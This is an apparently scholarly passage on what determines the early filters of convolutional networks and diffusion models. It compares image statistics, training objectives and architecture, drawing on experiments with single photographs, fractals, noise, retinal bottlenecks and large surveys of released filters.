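Testing colour avoids the problem because a square grid does not favour any hue. Benjamin and colleagues shifted the hue of every ImageNet pixel by 90 degrees on the colour circle and trained ResNet18 on the result. The peaks in the network's hue sensitivity shifted correspondingly. This is a clearer match between input statistics and learned preferences, although they measured each layer's response to uniform colours rather than the number of filters of each colour.

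### Why common features have an advantage

Benjamin and colleagues attribute these preferences to the gradual way gradient descent learns. They illustrate this with a linear network that reconstructs small greyscale images. The perfect solution copies every principal component equally well, so any unevenness must come from the learning process.

For a single layer that starts at zero, the sensitivity to component i after t steps is

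1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ,

where η is the step size and λᵢ² is the component's variance, as before. The network therefore learns the broadest waves first and the finest ones last.

Chowers and Weiss's formula for classifiers contains the same expression divided by λᵢ, which moves the peak to an intermediate frequency. Reconstruction and classification therefore lead to different energy profiles, even with the same photographs and optimizer. Even at level 1 (sensitivity to each spatial frequency), a prediction from image statistics depends on the task.

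In Henderson and Serences's networks, the preference for common orientations was generally strongest after 100,000 training steps and weaker after 400,000. This would be expected if the networks learn common orientations first and rarer ones later.

Common features could also have an advantage because they are more useful for the task. To separate the effects of frequency and usefulness, Benjamin and colleagues trained a three-layer network to identify the orientation of gratings. The most common orientation appeared three times as often as the rarest. They then removed some of the labels for common orientations, so that the dataset contained the same total information about each orientation. An orientation that was three times as common had labels that were a third as informative.

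The first layer still became more sensitive to the common orientations. In another version, all orientations were equally common but some had more informative labels, and the first layer became more sensitive to those. Frequency and usefulness therefore each had an effect. Because these gratings filled the whole image, the experiment provides no evidence about level 2 (localized and oriented shapes).

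Benjamin and colleagues add that a network does not learn a feature that carries no information about the labels, however common it is. Chowers and Weiss, however, found similar energy profiles with true and random labels. The results probably differ because Benjamin and colleagues never showed a network the same grating image twice. Chowers and Weiss trained repeatedly on a fixed set of photographs, which lets a network memorize accidental correlations between images and labels.

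### A single photograph

If early filters depend mainly on the statistics of small patches, a network should need few photographs to learn those filters. *A critical analysis of self-supervision* tests this by training on about 1.3 million images made from a single photograph of 2560 × 1920 pixels. Each image is a region of the photograph, sometimes as small as a thousandth of the whole, that was rotated by up to 35 degrees, recoloured and rescaled to a fixed size.

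AlexNet was then trained on these images with three self-supervised methods. BiGAN generates images and learns to map them back to the random numbers that produced them. RotNet predicts how far an image has been rotated, and DeepCluster predicts which cluster an image belongs to. All three produced edge detectors and colour blobs in the first layer, but BiGAN produced many edge detectors, while DeepCluster produced many similar, point-like filters.

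To measure how useful each layer was, the study trained a linear classifier on its output. The table shows the accuracy on ImageNet.

| Training | First layer | Fifth layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| True labels, 1.3 million photographs | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| BiGAN, 1.3 million photographs | 17.7% | 28.0% |
| BiGAN, one photograph | 20.4% | 16.0% |
| RotNet, 1.3 million photographs | 18.8% | 36.5% |
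| RotNet, one photograph | 19.9% | 21.9% |
| DeepCluster, 1.3 million photographs | 18.0% | 30.6% |
| DeepCluster, one photograph | 20.7% | 21.0% |

One photograph was enough to train the first layer but not the fifth. The photograph's small advantage over the full collection in the first layer may not be real, because some of the figures come from earlier work with a slightly different set-up.

The first-layer result is less surprising given how many patches the photograph contains. An 11 × 11 filter fits in almost 5 million positions, far more than the number of patches Bell and Sejnowski needed to learn edge detectors. The result is consistent with the theory of nonlinear Hebbian learning, but also with any explanation in which early filters depend on local structure.

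Augmentation was essential. In a smaller experiment, a network learned from a single drawing, and a linear classifier on its first layer was tested on CIFAR-10. Training on identical copies of the drawing gave 57.9% accuracy, about the same as random filters (57.8%). Random rescaling alone raised accuracy to 67.9%, and adding rotation and colour changes raised it only to 68.1%. Rescaling shows the network the same edges at many sizes, so the statistics that produced these filters came from both the drawing and the augmentation.

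Comparing the drawing with the photograph is also a modest test of whether image content matters. RotNet and DeepCluster learned less crisp and less useful filters from the drawing. That difference is plausible, but nobody had predicted it from the drawing's statistics.

### Fractals

*Pre-training without Natural Images* (Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues, 2021) replaced photographs with fractals. A set of two to eight random transformations defines each category. To draw an image, a program starts from a point, repeatedly applies one of the transformations to it, and marks each new position on a black background. Small changes to the set produce different images in the same category. The main collection has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each. The network still learns to classify images, but into new categories, so the labels change as well as the images.

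Researchers trained ResNet50 on fractals drawn by a computer program and then retrained it on photographs. In one comparison, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.4% when the program drew the fractals with single pixels and 92.1% when it used patterns of 3 × 3 pixels. Local structure in the training images therefore affected how well the network transferred. However, retraining can change every layer, so the gain does not show that the first-layer filters were better.

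Kataoka and colleagues report that the convolutional layers of fractal-trained networks look distinctive when visualized, and such networks also stand out in a survey of released filters. Different images thus appear to produce different filters, even when the network can learn to classify photographs well. This counts against the idea that any structured images lead to the same filters. It does not contradict the theory, because the fractal images are scattered bright marks on black, and their statistics are very different from those of photographs.

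The original fractals were grey. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) uses coloured fractals to train vision transformers and describes the resulting features as related to colour. This is consistent with the argument that a network needs differences between colour channels to learn colour detectors.

### Random shapes and noise

*Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (Baradad, Wulff and colleagues, 2021) compared many kinds of artificial image using contrastive learning. This method needs no labels, so the objective stays the same when the images change.

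Some of their images are "dead leaves", which are random overlapping shapes that cover the whole picture. Others are noise with some statistical properties of photographs, such as the strength of each frequency and the distribution of colours. A third kind comes from StyleGAN, an image-generating network, with random, untrained weights. In the most successful version, the network's filters were wavelets (localized wave patterns) arranged to create visible oriented structures.

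They trained ResNet50 on 1.3 million images of each kind and then trained a linear classifier on its output to recognize 100 ImageNet categories.

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 86.1% |
| Photographs of places | 76.0% |
| Untrained StyleGAN, oriented | 58.7% |
| Noise with natural frequencies, colours and wavelet statistics | 56.0% |
| Fractals | 44.1% |
| Dead leaves | 38.3% |
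| None (random weights) | 10.8% |

Training on any of the four artificial image sets gave much higher accuracy than no training, but much lower accuracy than training on photographs. Dead leaves images have the clearest edges but gave the lowest accuracy of the four. Baradad and colleagues conclude that training images should be diverse and share structural properties with photographs.

The scores measure the output of the whole network, so they do not show which filters the first layer learned and can be misleading about them. In the single-photograph experiment, the first layer was as good as after normal training, but the fifth was much worse.

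### Oriented filters with and without edges

Learning Gabor-like filters from dead leaves images would support the theory. The borders between shapes in these images give localized edge detectors heavy-tailed responses, just as object outlines do in photographs. One version contains only upright squares, and another contains squares at random angles. The first should produce mainly horizontal and vertical filters, and the second should produce filters at all orientations. Comparing them would directly test level 3 (the exact mix), especially since the two versions can otherwise have very similar statistics.

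Baradad and colleagues' wavelet model generates images without recognizable objects. It starts with Gaussian noise and adjusts it until the responses of small oriented wavelets have a chosen distribution. The probability density falls off as exp(−|c/α|^β), where c is the response, α sets the scale and β is between 0.4 and 0.8. The kurtosis is about 52 at β = 0.4 and 9 at β = 0.8, compared with 6 for a Laplace distribution. Localized oriented filters therefore have heavy-tailed responses to these images by construction, and the theory predicts that a suitable learning rule will find such filters even without objects in the images.

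Noise that matches only the frequencies of photographs contains no edges, because its sinusoids have random phases. On this noise, the distribution of a filter's responses depends only on how strongly the filter responds to each frequency. Scrambling the phases of a Gabor filter's own sinusoids spreads its weights over the whole patch, but leaves the distribution of its responses, and therefore the average of F, practically the same. Nonlinear Hebbian learning therefore does not favor the localized filter over the scrambled one.

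Horizontal and vertical waves are especially strong in Baradad and colleagues' frequency-matched noise, and a sinusoid that fills the patch is already oriented, so an oriented filter would challenge the theory only if it were also localized. Networks did not learn filters that were both oriented and localized in the Gaussian controls of Ingrosso and Goldt and of Redman and colleagues, but those networks were fully connected and learned from labels.

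Localized filters in a convolutional network trained on this noise would not disprove the theory, because augmentation can add edges, for example at the borders of a rotated image. The contrastive objective can also favour localization, since Torralba and Weiss obtained much more localized filters when they used stronger augmentations. A convincing test would train the same contrastive network on frequency-matched noise and on wavelet noise with the same covariance, using augmentations that add no edges. If the first-layer filters were equally localized in both cases, the cause would have to be the objective, the architecture or the optimizer.

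## Architecture as a rival explanation

Hadji and Wildes (2020) argue in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* that the mathematics of convolution leads networks to learn such filters whatever the training images contain. An oriented bandpass filter, such as a Gabor filter, responds to a limited range of spatial frequencies at one orientation. If they are right, the filters that different networks share are evidence about the networks' architecture rather than about photographs.

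### The eigenfunction argument

Convolution slides a filter h over a signal f and computes a weighted sum at each position:

(f * h)(x) = ∫ f(x − a) h(a) da.

Suppose the signal is a regular wave of frequency u, written as the complex exponential e^(iux) = cos(ux) + i sin(ux). Since e^(iu(x−a)) = e^(iux) e^(−iua), the first factor comes out of the integral:

(f * h)(x) = e^(iux) ∫ h(a) e^(−iua) da.

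The output is the same wave multiplied by a number that depends on the frequency and the filter. A function with this property is an eigenfunction of the operation, and the number is its eigenvalue. For example, the filter (¼, ½, ¼) reduces a wave with a 4-pixel cycle to 50% of its height and a wave with an 8-pixel cycle to 85%, without changing their shape.

These waves extend forever, but a network's filter covers only a small area. Hadji and Wildes therefore multiply a wave of frequency u₀ by a window w(x), which is highest at the centre and falls off on all sides. The resulting filter responds to a wave of frequency u with strength

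∫ w(x) e^(−i(u−u₀)x) dx.

This is largest at u₀ and falls off on either side, so the filter passes a band of frequencies around u₀. A Gaussian window gives a Gabor-like filter. Hadji and Wildes conclude that convolution defines the filters a network learns, "independent of their input or training", and they predict oriented bandpass filters in every convolutional layer.

### From eigenfunctions to weights

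The derivation does not explain why training would produce these filters, because its equation is true for every filter h, including (¼, ½, ¼) and a filter with random weights. The wave in the equation is the input to the convolution, not the filter.

Hadji and Wildes fill this gap by assuming that training makes a network represent as much of its input as possible, and that windowed waves are the natural way to do so. But many other sets of filters represent the whole input, such as filters that each copy one pixel, or a large enough set of random filters. In Chowers and Weiss's experiments, freezing 64 random filters in the first layer barely affected the accuracy of deep networks.

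The argument also contains no equation for how the weights change. Gradient descent moves the weights towards the eigenfunctions of convolution only if the patches or the error signals drive them there.

The square window around each filter is another assumption of the architecture. The filter ends abruptly at the window's border, and a plain sinusoid cut off there fits the architecture just as well as a Gabor filter. Torralba and Weiss's convolutional network learned such sinusoids when the augmentations were simple. Convolution is also not necessary for localization, since ICA learns Gabor-like filters from separate image patches and fully connected networks can learn localized filters.

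Convolution probably does have a weaker effect. It applies the same filter at every position, so the filter learns from patches pooled across the whole image. Pooling evens out differences between positions, which helps make the principal components of the patches approximately sinusoidal. This may be why convolutional networks often learn wave-like filters. But the images still determine how much variance each wave has, which affects the energy profile (level 1). The eigenfunction argument applies equally to all frequencies, so it cannot predict the profile.

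### Fits to trained networks

Hadji and Wildes fitted a Gabor-like function to every convolutional filter in trained versions of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG16, and measured the root-mean-square difference between each filter and its fit. In AlexNet's first layer, the median difference was below 0.04, which is the difference produced by adding about 6% random noise to an ideal filter. For 95% of the filters in that layer, the difference was below 0.15. In AlexNet's later layers, the median was below 0.02. ResNet-50 and VGG16 had larger differences in the first layer, with VGG16's the largest, and similarly small ones in later layers.

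These numbers are hard to interpret because the difference depends on the size of the weights, and Hadji and Wildes do not say whether they scaled the weights to a common size. One common rule gives random starting weights a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of weights in the filter. For a filter of 3 × 3 pixels with 256 input channels, this is 0.03. Such a random filter would differ by only 0.03 from a filter of all zeros, so a small difference doesn't necessarily mean the filter is Gabor-like.

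For the first layers, the same rule gives 0.07 for AlexNet, 0.12 for ResNet-50 and 0.27 for VGG16. The differences that Hadji and Wildes found follow the same order. The comparison is rough because training changes the weights, but the pattern across networks may simply reflect weight size.

Fitting the same function to random filters would show how much of the agreement is due to training, but Hadji and Wildes do not report this control. The control matters most for 3 × 3 filters, because the function has at least three adjustable numbers and each filter has only nine weights per channel. Even a convincing fit would not distinguish between the two explanations, since all three networks had learned from photographs.

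### Learning from noise

Training on noise is a better test, because noise has no image structure. Hadji and Wildes did not run this test, but they cite Linsker (1986), whose *From basic network principles to neural architecture* describes a multilayer model with a Hebbian learning rule. Orientation-selective cells emerged in one layer without any input from the environment. *Can Simple Cells Learn Curves?*, a later study of Hebbian learning, notes that the only input was random noise.

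Noise gains structure when it passes through several layers. Suppose each cell in the second layer averages three neighbouring inputs that vary independently. Adjacent cells then share two of their three inputs, so their activities have a correlation of 2/3, and cells two positions apart have a correlation of 1/3. A Hebbian rule in the next layer can learn from these correlations, although they come from the wiring.

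Linsker's result therefore shows that oriented receptive fields can develop without photographs. However, it doesn't apply to the first layer of a convolutional classifier, which receives the noise directly. On white Gaussian noise, as on other whitened elliptical data, nonlinear Hebbian learning does not favor Gabor filters.

A similar argument applies to training with backpropagation. Suppose the patches are white Gaussian noise, do not overlap and have random labels. The symmetry that Maennel and colleagues used in their proof then holds for every rotation of patch space, not just for sign changes. Training is therefore as likely to produce a Gabor filter as any rotated version of it, and almost all the rotated versions look random.

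In ordinary convolutional networks the patches overlap and share pixels, so convolution might still have some effect on noise. One could test this directly by training AlexNet on white noise with random labels and measuring how localized its filters are.

### A narrow layer

Other parts of the architecture can change the kind of receptive field a network learns. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* (2019), Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues trained networks to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The first two layers modelled the retina and the rest modelled the brain. The second layer was narrow, to imitate the limited number of fibres in the optic nerve.

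The first layer had 32 channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole image. The second had 1, 2, 4 or 32 channels, and the later convolutional layers had 32. All filters covered 9 × 9 positions. Lindsey and colleagues calculated how a small change to each pixel of a blank image would affect each channel's response. The result approximates the channel's receptive field through all the layers up to that point.

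Most receptive fields in the second layer were oriented when it had 32 channels. With 4 or fewer channels, they had a centre-surround structure (a spot with a contrasting ring around it), and oriented receptive fields appeared one layer later. The oriented units mostly combined centre-surround units that lay along an edge. When two consecutive layers were narrow, both had centre-surround receptive fields, and orientation appeared in the next layer.

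The images, task and optimizer stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that architecture can determine whether receptive fields are oriented. It contradicts a general form of level 2 (localized and oriented shapes). But the change occurred in the second and third layers. The first layer, which was never narrow, had no clear structure with or without the bottleneck.

The receptive fields may be round because a single channel has to use the same filter everywhere. A filter for vertical edges would lose most horizontal ones, and later layers could not recover them. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues gave every unit in the first two layers its own weights but still limited the number of units. The receptive fields were again centre-surround, and they formed two groups, one with light centres and one with dark. The limit on the number of units therefore matters even when the filters can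 differ between positions.

Adding noise to the images and penalizing activity produced round filters in Karklin and Simoncelli's model. When Lindsey and colleagues did the same in a network without a bottleneck, the receptive fields stayed oriented at every setting that still allowed the network to do its task. The effect of noise thus depends on the rest of the model.

### The layers that follow

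The number of later layers also affects early processing. When Lindsey and colleagues added layers after a narrow second layer, the narrow layer's responses became closer to a linear function of the image and kept more information about the image. With fewer layers after it, the narrow layer separated the object classes better. A shallow network has to start extracting useful features early, while in a deep network later layers can do this.

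Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, found a related effect in the first layer. He trained networks with two to five layers on the same CIFAR-10 images, with the same loss and optimizer, and gave each network six first-layer filters of 5 × 5 pixels. In the two-layer networks, first-layer responses had higher kurtosis and the filters distinguished more strongly between object classes than in the deeper networks.

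This is evidence that architecture affects first-layer filters, but it does not show that the filters had different kinds of shapes. Slapik used the image position with the highest kurtosis for each filter and did not measure localization or orientation. If the responses were measured after rectification, a change in a unit's threshold could raise the kurtosis without changing the filter.

### Colour depends on both

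The bottleneck also affects how networks process colour. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, trained the same kind of network on colour images. They then tested it with uniform patches of different hues, and called a unit spectrally opponent if some hues raised its response above its level for a blank image and others lowered it below that level.

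When the second layer had a single channel, nearly all of its units were spectrally opponent, but fewer units in the next layer were. The most common opponent pair in the second layer was roughly red and green. Harris and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the units with greyscale gratings. With a narrow second layer, most units in it had opponent responses to different gratings, while most in the following layer did not. Without the bottleneck, the two layers were much more alike.

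In another experiment, Harris and colleagues kept the architecture and randomly shuffled the colour channels of the images. Spectral opponency disappeared completely, but opponent responses to greyscale gratings remained. The bottleneck influenced where in the network spectral opponency appeared, but the network could learn to compare colours only if the colour channels had consistent meanings across images.

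### Locality in diffusion models

A recent dispute about image generators raises a similar question. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. The best possible denoiser for a finite training set averages the training images xᵢ with weights proportional to

exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2σ²),

where x is the noisy image and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose two training images have squared distances of 1 and 2 from x. If σ² is 1, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38. If σ² is 0.05, the closer image gets practically all the weight. A network that learned this denoiser perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images, but real diffusion models generate new ones.

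*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) attributes the difference to two properties of convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a small area of the input, and equivariance means that the network treats every position the same way.

They calculated the best denoiser with these two restrictions. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding area with patches from anywhere in the training images and averages the centre pixels of the most similar patches. Different parts of a new image can therefore come from different training images. For example, suppose the training set contains only an all-black and an all-white image, and the area is 3 × 3 pixels. The denoiser can then generate any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the area centred on it.

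Given the same starting noise as a trained network, this theory closely predicted the images the network produced. The median r², the share of variation that the prediction explains, was about 0.9 or higher for convolutional networks on four image collections. But Kamb and Ganguli measured the size of the area in trained networks rather than deriving it, and found that it shrank as the noise decreased. The fit therefore shows that the networks behave locally but doesn't explain why.

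### Locality from pixel correlations

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the locality comes from the statistics of the training images. They start from the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser. It multiplies each principal component of the noisy image by v/(v + σ²), where v is the component's variance in the training images and σ² is the noise variance.

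In the earlier two-pixel example, the sum has a variance of 1.9 and the difference has a variance of 0.1. If σ² is 1, the Wiener filter multiplies the sum by 0.66 and the difference by 0.09. To estimate one pixel, it gives that pixel a weight of 0.37 and its neighbour a weight of 0.28. If σ² is 0.01, the two weights are 0.95 and 0.04. The estimate becomes more local as the noise decreases, although nothing in the denoiser limits the area it can use.

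Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly an output pixel depended on each input pixel in the Wiener filter and in two trained networks, a convolutional U-Net and a diffusion transformer. Every patch in the transformer can exchange information with every other patch, but on CIFAR-10 its patterns of dependence were local and similar to those of the U-Net and the Wiener filter. On centred photographs of faces, the patterns in a U-Net differed between positions, and a pixel near one eye could depend on distant parts of the face.

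They also added a faint letter W in a random colour to each CIFAR-10 image, which made all the pixels in the W correlated with each other. A new U-Net trained on these images developed a W-shaped pattern of dependence. The architecture was the same as before, so this is strong evidence that pixel correlations can determine which pixels a denoiser uses.

The table compares how well several theories predict the images generated by a U-Net, measured by r². A negative value means the prediction is worse than always guessing the average. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) proposed another patch-based theory in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*. Lukoianov and colleagues' own method compares images only at the pixels to which the Wiener filter gives enough weight.

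| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best denoiser for the training set | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net, different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's theory scores much lower here than in their own tests. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, so the figures are not directly comparable. The last row also shows how much the theories leave unexplained, especially for digits, where a second network predicts far better than any of them.

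The two explanations can be reconciled, because data statistics can shape the pattern of dependence only within the area that the architecture allows. In Kamb and Ganguli's experiments, a ResNet could use at most 17 × 17 pixels of each 32 × 32 image, while a U-Net could use the whole image. When both learned from the same faces, the U-Net's behaviour depended on position and the ResNet's was closer to the equivariant theory. In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues also give architecture a role, mainly in capturing the locality already in the data.

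Second-order statistics alone can make a denoiser local, whereas localized filters in the Gaussian controls required higher-order statistics. This is because a denoiser estimates a particular pixel, and nearby pixels are usually the most informative. A hidden unit in a classifier has no assigned pixel, so pairwise correlations do not favour a localized filter over a wave. The diffusion results therefore do not explain Gabor filters in the first layer.

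### Why separately trained models agree

Diffusion models trained on different photographs often generate similar images from the same starting noise. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. Models trained on different sets generated images that were more similar to each other than to the nearest training images, so memorization cannot explain the agreement.

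A linear model explains much of it. If the starting noise is strong, the model scales the noise to unit variance, multiplies each principal component by its standard deviation in the photographs, and adds the mean image. Two large random sets of faces have nearly the same mean and covariance, so they give nearly the same result.

With less data, errors in the estimated covariance act like extra noise. On average, the linear denoiser behaves as if the noise variance were κ instead of σ², where

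κ = σ² + (κ/n) Σᵢ vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ),

n is the number of training images and vᵢ is the variance of component i. Suppose half the components have a variance of 1 and the rest have a variance of 0.1, σ² is 0.1, and there are twice as many images as components. Then κ is about 0.147. The factor for the strong components falls only from 0.91 to 0.87, but the factor for the weak ones falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Fine detail, which has little variance, therefore needs more training images.

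Wang and colleagues tested the role of these statistics by splitting the photographs into two sets with different means or variances along one principal component. The models then agreed much less. With random splits, the theory also predicted which starting noise would lead to larger differences, but the correlation was only 0.33 for U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces, and the actual differences were much larger than predicted. Architecture also mattered, since the transformers agreed with each other more than the U-Nets did at every training set size.

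Two diffusion models could turn the same noise into the same face even if their first-layer filters look quite different. Wang and colleagues point out that the training images determine the ideal denoiser uniquely, whereas some other image generators can rotate their internal coordinates without changing the distribution of images they produce. But a diffusion model's first-layer filters can also be rotated without changing its output, at least where the hidden layers are linear, because a later layer can undo the rotation.

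## Surveys of filters in released networks

Controlled experiments isolate causes but cover only a few networks. Researchers have released many trained networks, so anyone can compare filters across a much wider range of tasks, architectures and images. If photographs largely determine the early filters, networks trained on photographs should have similar early filters even when their tasks and architectures differ.

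### A collection of 1.46 billion filters

*CNN Filter DB*, assembled by Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper, contains 1,464,797,156 filters of 3 × 3 pixels from 647 networks. The networks perform 11 tasks, including classification, segmentation (labelling each pixel) and image generation. They were trained on 71 datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to medical scans and astronomical images.

The collection counts each 3 × 3 slice of weights as a separate filter. A first-layer filter that covers three colour channels therefore counts as three, and the comparison leaves out how the filter combines colours. Most slices also come from deep layers. The average layer contributes about 68,000 slices, while the 64 filters in VGG's first layer contribute 192.

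To compare patterns rather than sizes, Gavrikov and Keuper divide each slice by its largest absolute weight. They then compute the principal components of the slices, which are nine basic patterns. Every slice is the average slice plus a weighted sum of these patterns, and the weights in this sum are its coefficients. For each pattern i, they make a histogram of the coefficients in each of two groups of networks, Pᵢ and Qᵢ. The drift between the groups is

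D = Σᵢ aᵢ Σₓ (Pᵢ(x) − Qᵢ(x)) log(Pᵢ(x)/Qᵢ(x)),

where x runs over the bins of the histogram and aᵢ is the share of the variance that pattern i explains. Identical histograms give zero. If a coefficient is positive half the time in one group and 90% of the time in the other, a histogram with only two bins gives 0.88 for that pattern.

Because D treats each pattern separately, it can miss differences in orientation. Suppose one pattern detects vertical edges and another detects horizontal edges. In one group of networks, the two coefficients are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often. In the other, they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often. Each coefficient has the same histogram in both groups, so the drift is zero, but their filters detect edges along opposite diagonals. A low drift is therefore only weak evidence that two groups have the same mix of filters (level 3).

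### Small drifts and outliers

The drift was small between most tasks and most image categories. It was much larger between individual networks, averaging 0.90 along the first principal component across all pairs. When Gavrikov and Keuper retrained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, the total drift stayed below 0.0006. The two figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is far too large to come from random starting weights alone.

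Architecture probably explains part of the difference between networks' filters. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) surveyed a smaller set of 391 networks in *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* and found the largest drifts between individual architectures. Within a family such as the ResNet classifiers, the drift was negligible and mostly independent of the training data. They also concluded that drifts between tasks were higher, even for related architectures trained on the same data. But with the larger collection, they describe the drifts as mostly independent of the task, so the evidence on tasks depends on which networks the survey includes.

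The discriminators of generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the clearest outliers. In a GAN, a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The discriminators' coefficients were nearly Gaussian and varied about equally along all nine patterns, like those of random starting weights. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the discriminator can no longer tell real images from generated ones by the end of training. Generators had ordinary filters, although training uses the same photographs for both networks. The images alone therefore cannot explain the difference, but the two networks differ in architecture as well as objective.

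In most networks, the coefficients vary less along the less important patterns, but networks trained on fractals did not show this trend. They had fewer defective layers than average, so poor training is an unlikely explanation. The difference is evidence that the images matter, although the fractal networks also learned different categories.

Networks trained on medical images differed because many of their filters were close to zero. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most of the drift in the collection to defective layers, whose filters are nearly zero, nearly identical or nearly random. But when they removed these layers, they found no clear relation between defects and drift, so this explanation remains uncertain.

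The collection also contains ImageNet classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes. Compared with ordinary ImageNet classifiers, these had more varied filters at every depth and almost no near-zero filters in the deeper layers. So the training objective can affect the mix of filters even when the original photographs are the same. The survey did not measure spatial frequency, so it does not test whether adversarial training makes filters less sensitive to fine detail.

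### Large differences in early layers

Classifiers differed most in their first and last layers. The first-layer differences are surprising if one expects early filters to be universal because they are closest to the images.

The result does not directly concern the filters in which Gabor shapes are easiest to see. The collection leaves out AlexNet's first-layer filters, which are 11 × 11 pixels, and the 7 × 7 pixel first-layer filters of a standard ResNet for ImageNet. It also groups layers by tenths of a network's depth, so for a deep ResNet the earliest group contains several layers after the first but not the first itself.

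The differences between early layers are evidence against a universal mix of small filters, but they are compatible with larger filters having localized, oriented shapes (level 2).

### Why similar filters do not identify a cause

Of the 647 networks, 355 classify ImageNet photographs. Many networks for other tasks are also built around a classification network, often with pretrained weights. Networks that start from the same weights may have similar filters for that reason alone, so a hundred networks adapted from one original provide little more evidence about what determines filters than the original does.

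Most of the remaining networks also use convolution and were trained on natural images by gradient descent. If any one of these three properties determined the filters, a survey would find similar filters throughout the collection.

Surveys are better at testing whether all networks learn the same filters than at explaining why filters differ. A single well-trained network with clearly different filters is enough to refute the universal claim. To find out why its filters differ, researchers have to change its training images, objective and architecture one at a time.

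### The same spatial patterns at different depths

Guth and Ménard trained their own VGG networks, which gave them more control. From the second layer on, the filters' leading eigenvectors were similar across networks that differed in filter size, in the photographs they were trained on, or in whether their labels were true or random. The first layer's eigenvectors differed, and Guth and Ménard do not explain why.

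The shared patterns were slightly wider in deeper layers, and the layers differed mainly in how much each pattern contributed. The resemblance is strong, but the comparison is by eye and doesn't measure how close the match is.

Such patterns can be similar even when the input statistics are quite different. For example, suppose three pixels in a row each have variance 1, neighbours have correlation a, and the two outer pixels have correlation b. Then (1, 0, −1) is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix for any a and b. The other two eigenvectors have the form (1, c, 1), where c changes only slowly with the correlations.

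| Correlations | Patterns | Variances |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.81 | (1, 1.03, 1), (1, 0, −1), (1, −1.93, 1) | 2.74, 0.19, 0.07 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.25 | (1, 1.19, 1), (1, 0, −1), (1, −1.69, 1) | 1.84, 0.75, 0.41 |

The variance of the finest pattern rises almost sixfold, but its shape barely changes. The alignment theorem predicts that filters inherit their eigenvectors from their input when the patches are Gaussian and the labels are random. If the same is true here, the input correlations need only depend on distance and fade gradually for the eigenvectors to be similar. This would explain why the layers share patterns but use them in different proportions. It also means that universal eigenvectors are weak evidence for the influence of photographs, since many other inputs have such correlations.

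### Sampling filters from a formula

An ordinary convolutional layer combines positions and channels in one step. A depthwise separable layer uses two steps. The depthwise step applies one spatial filter to each channel, and the pointwise step then mixes the channels separately at each position. Each channel has only one spatial filter, which makes these filters easier to study.

In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) computed the covariance of the depthwise filters in trained networks, drew random filters from a Gaussian distribution with this covariance, and used them as starting weights in new networks. For all but the smallest filters, this usually worked better than ordinary random weights, even when the covariance came from a network with a different width, depth or filter size. For a network with 256 filters per layer,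 covariances from a network with 32 worked better than covariances from another network with 256.

They then replaced the measured covariance with a formula. Let p and q be positions relative to the centre of the filter, and let Z(p) = exp(−|p|²/2s), where s controls the width. Apart from effects at the borders and a correction that makes the matrix a valid covariance, the covariance of the weights at p and q is

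½ [(Z(p) + Z(q)) Z(p − q) − Z(p) Z(q)].

With s = π/2, a weight at the centre has variance 0.50 and a weight three pixels to the side has variance 0.06, so the filters are strongest in the middle. The centre weight has a correlation of 0.55 with its immediate neighbour, which makes the filters smooth. The weights one pixel to the left and right of the centre have a correlation of −0.13, which slightly favours filters that are light on one side and dark on the other.

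The width s increases with depth. In one setting for CIFAR-10, it rises from 0.08 in the first depthwise layer to 1.9 in the last. At 0.08, a weight next to the centre has only 0.4% of the centre's variance, so the filters in the first depthwise layer practically copy one pixel. But an earlier layer has already converted small image patches into channels, so these are not the network's first filters.

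The table gives accuracy on ImageNet after 50 passes through the training images, using the better of two settings for the sampled filters. ConvNeXt and ConvMixer are networks with large depthwise filters.

| Network | Frozen, ordinary random | Frozen, sampled | Trained, ordinary start | Trained, sampled start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 64.2% | 75.2% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| ConvMixer-1024/32 | 64.9% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 75.0% |
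| ConvNeXt-Atto | 51.4% | 64.5% | 70.0% | 68.1% |

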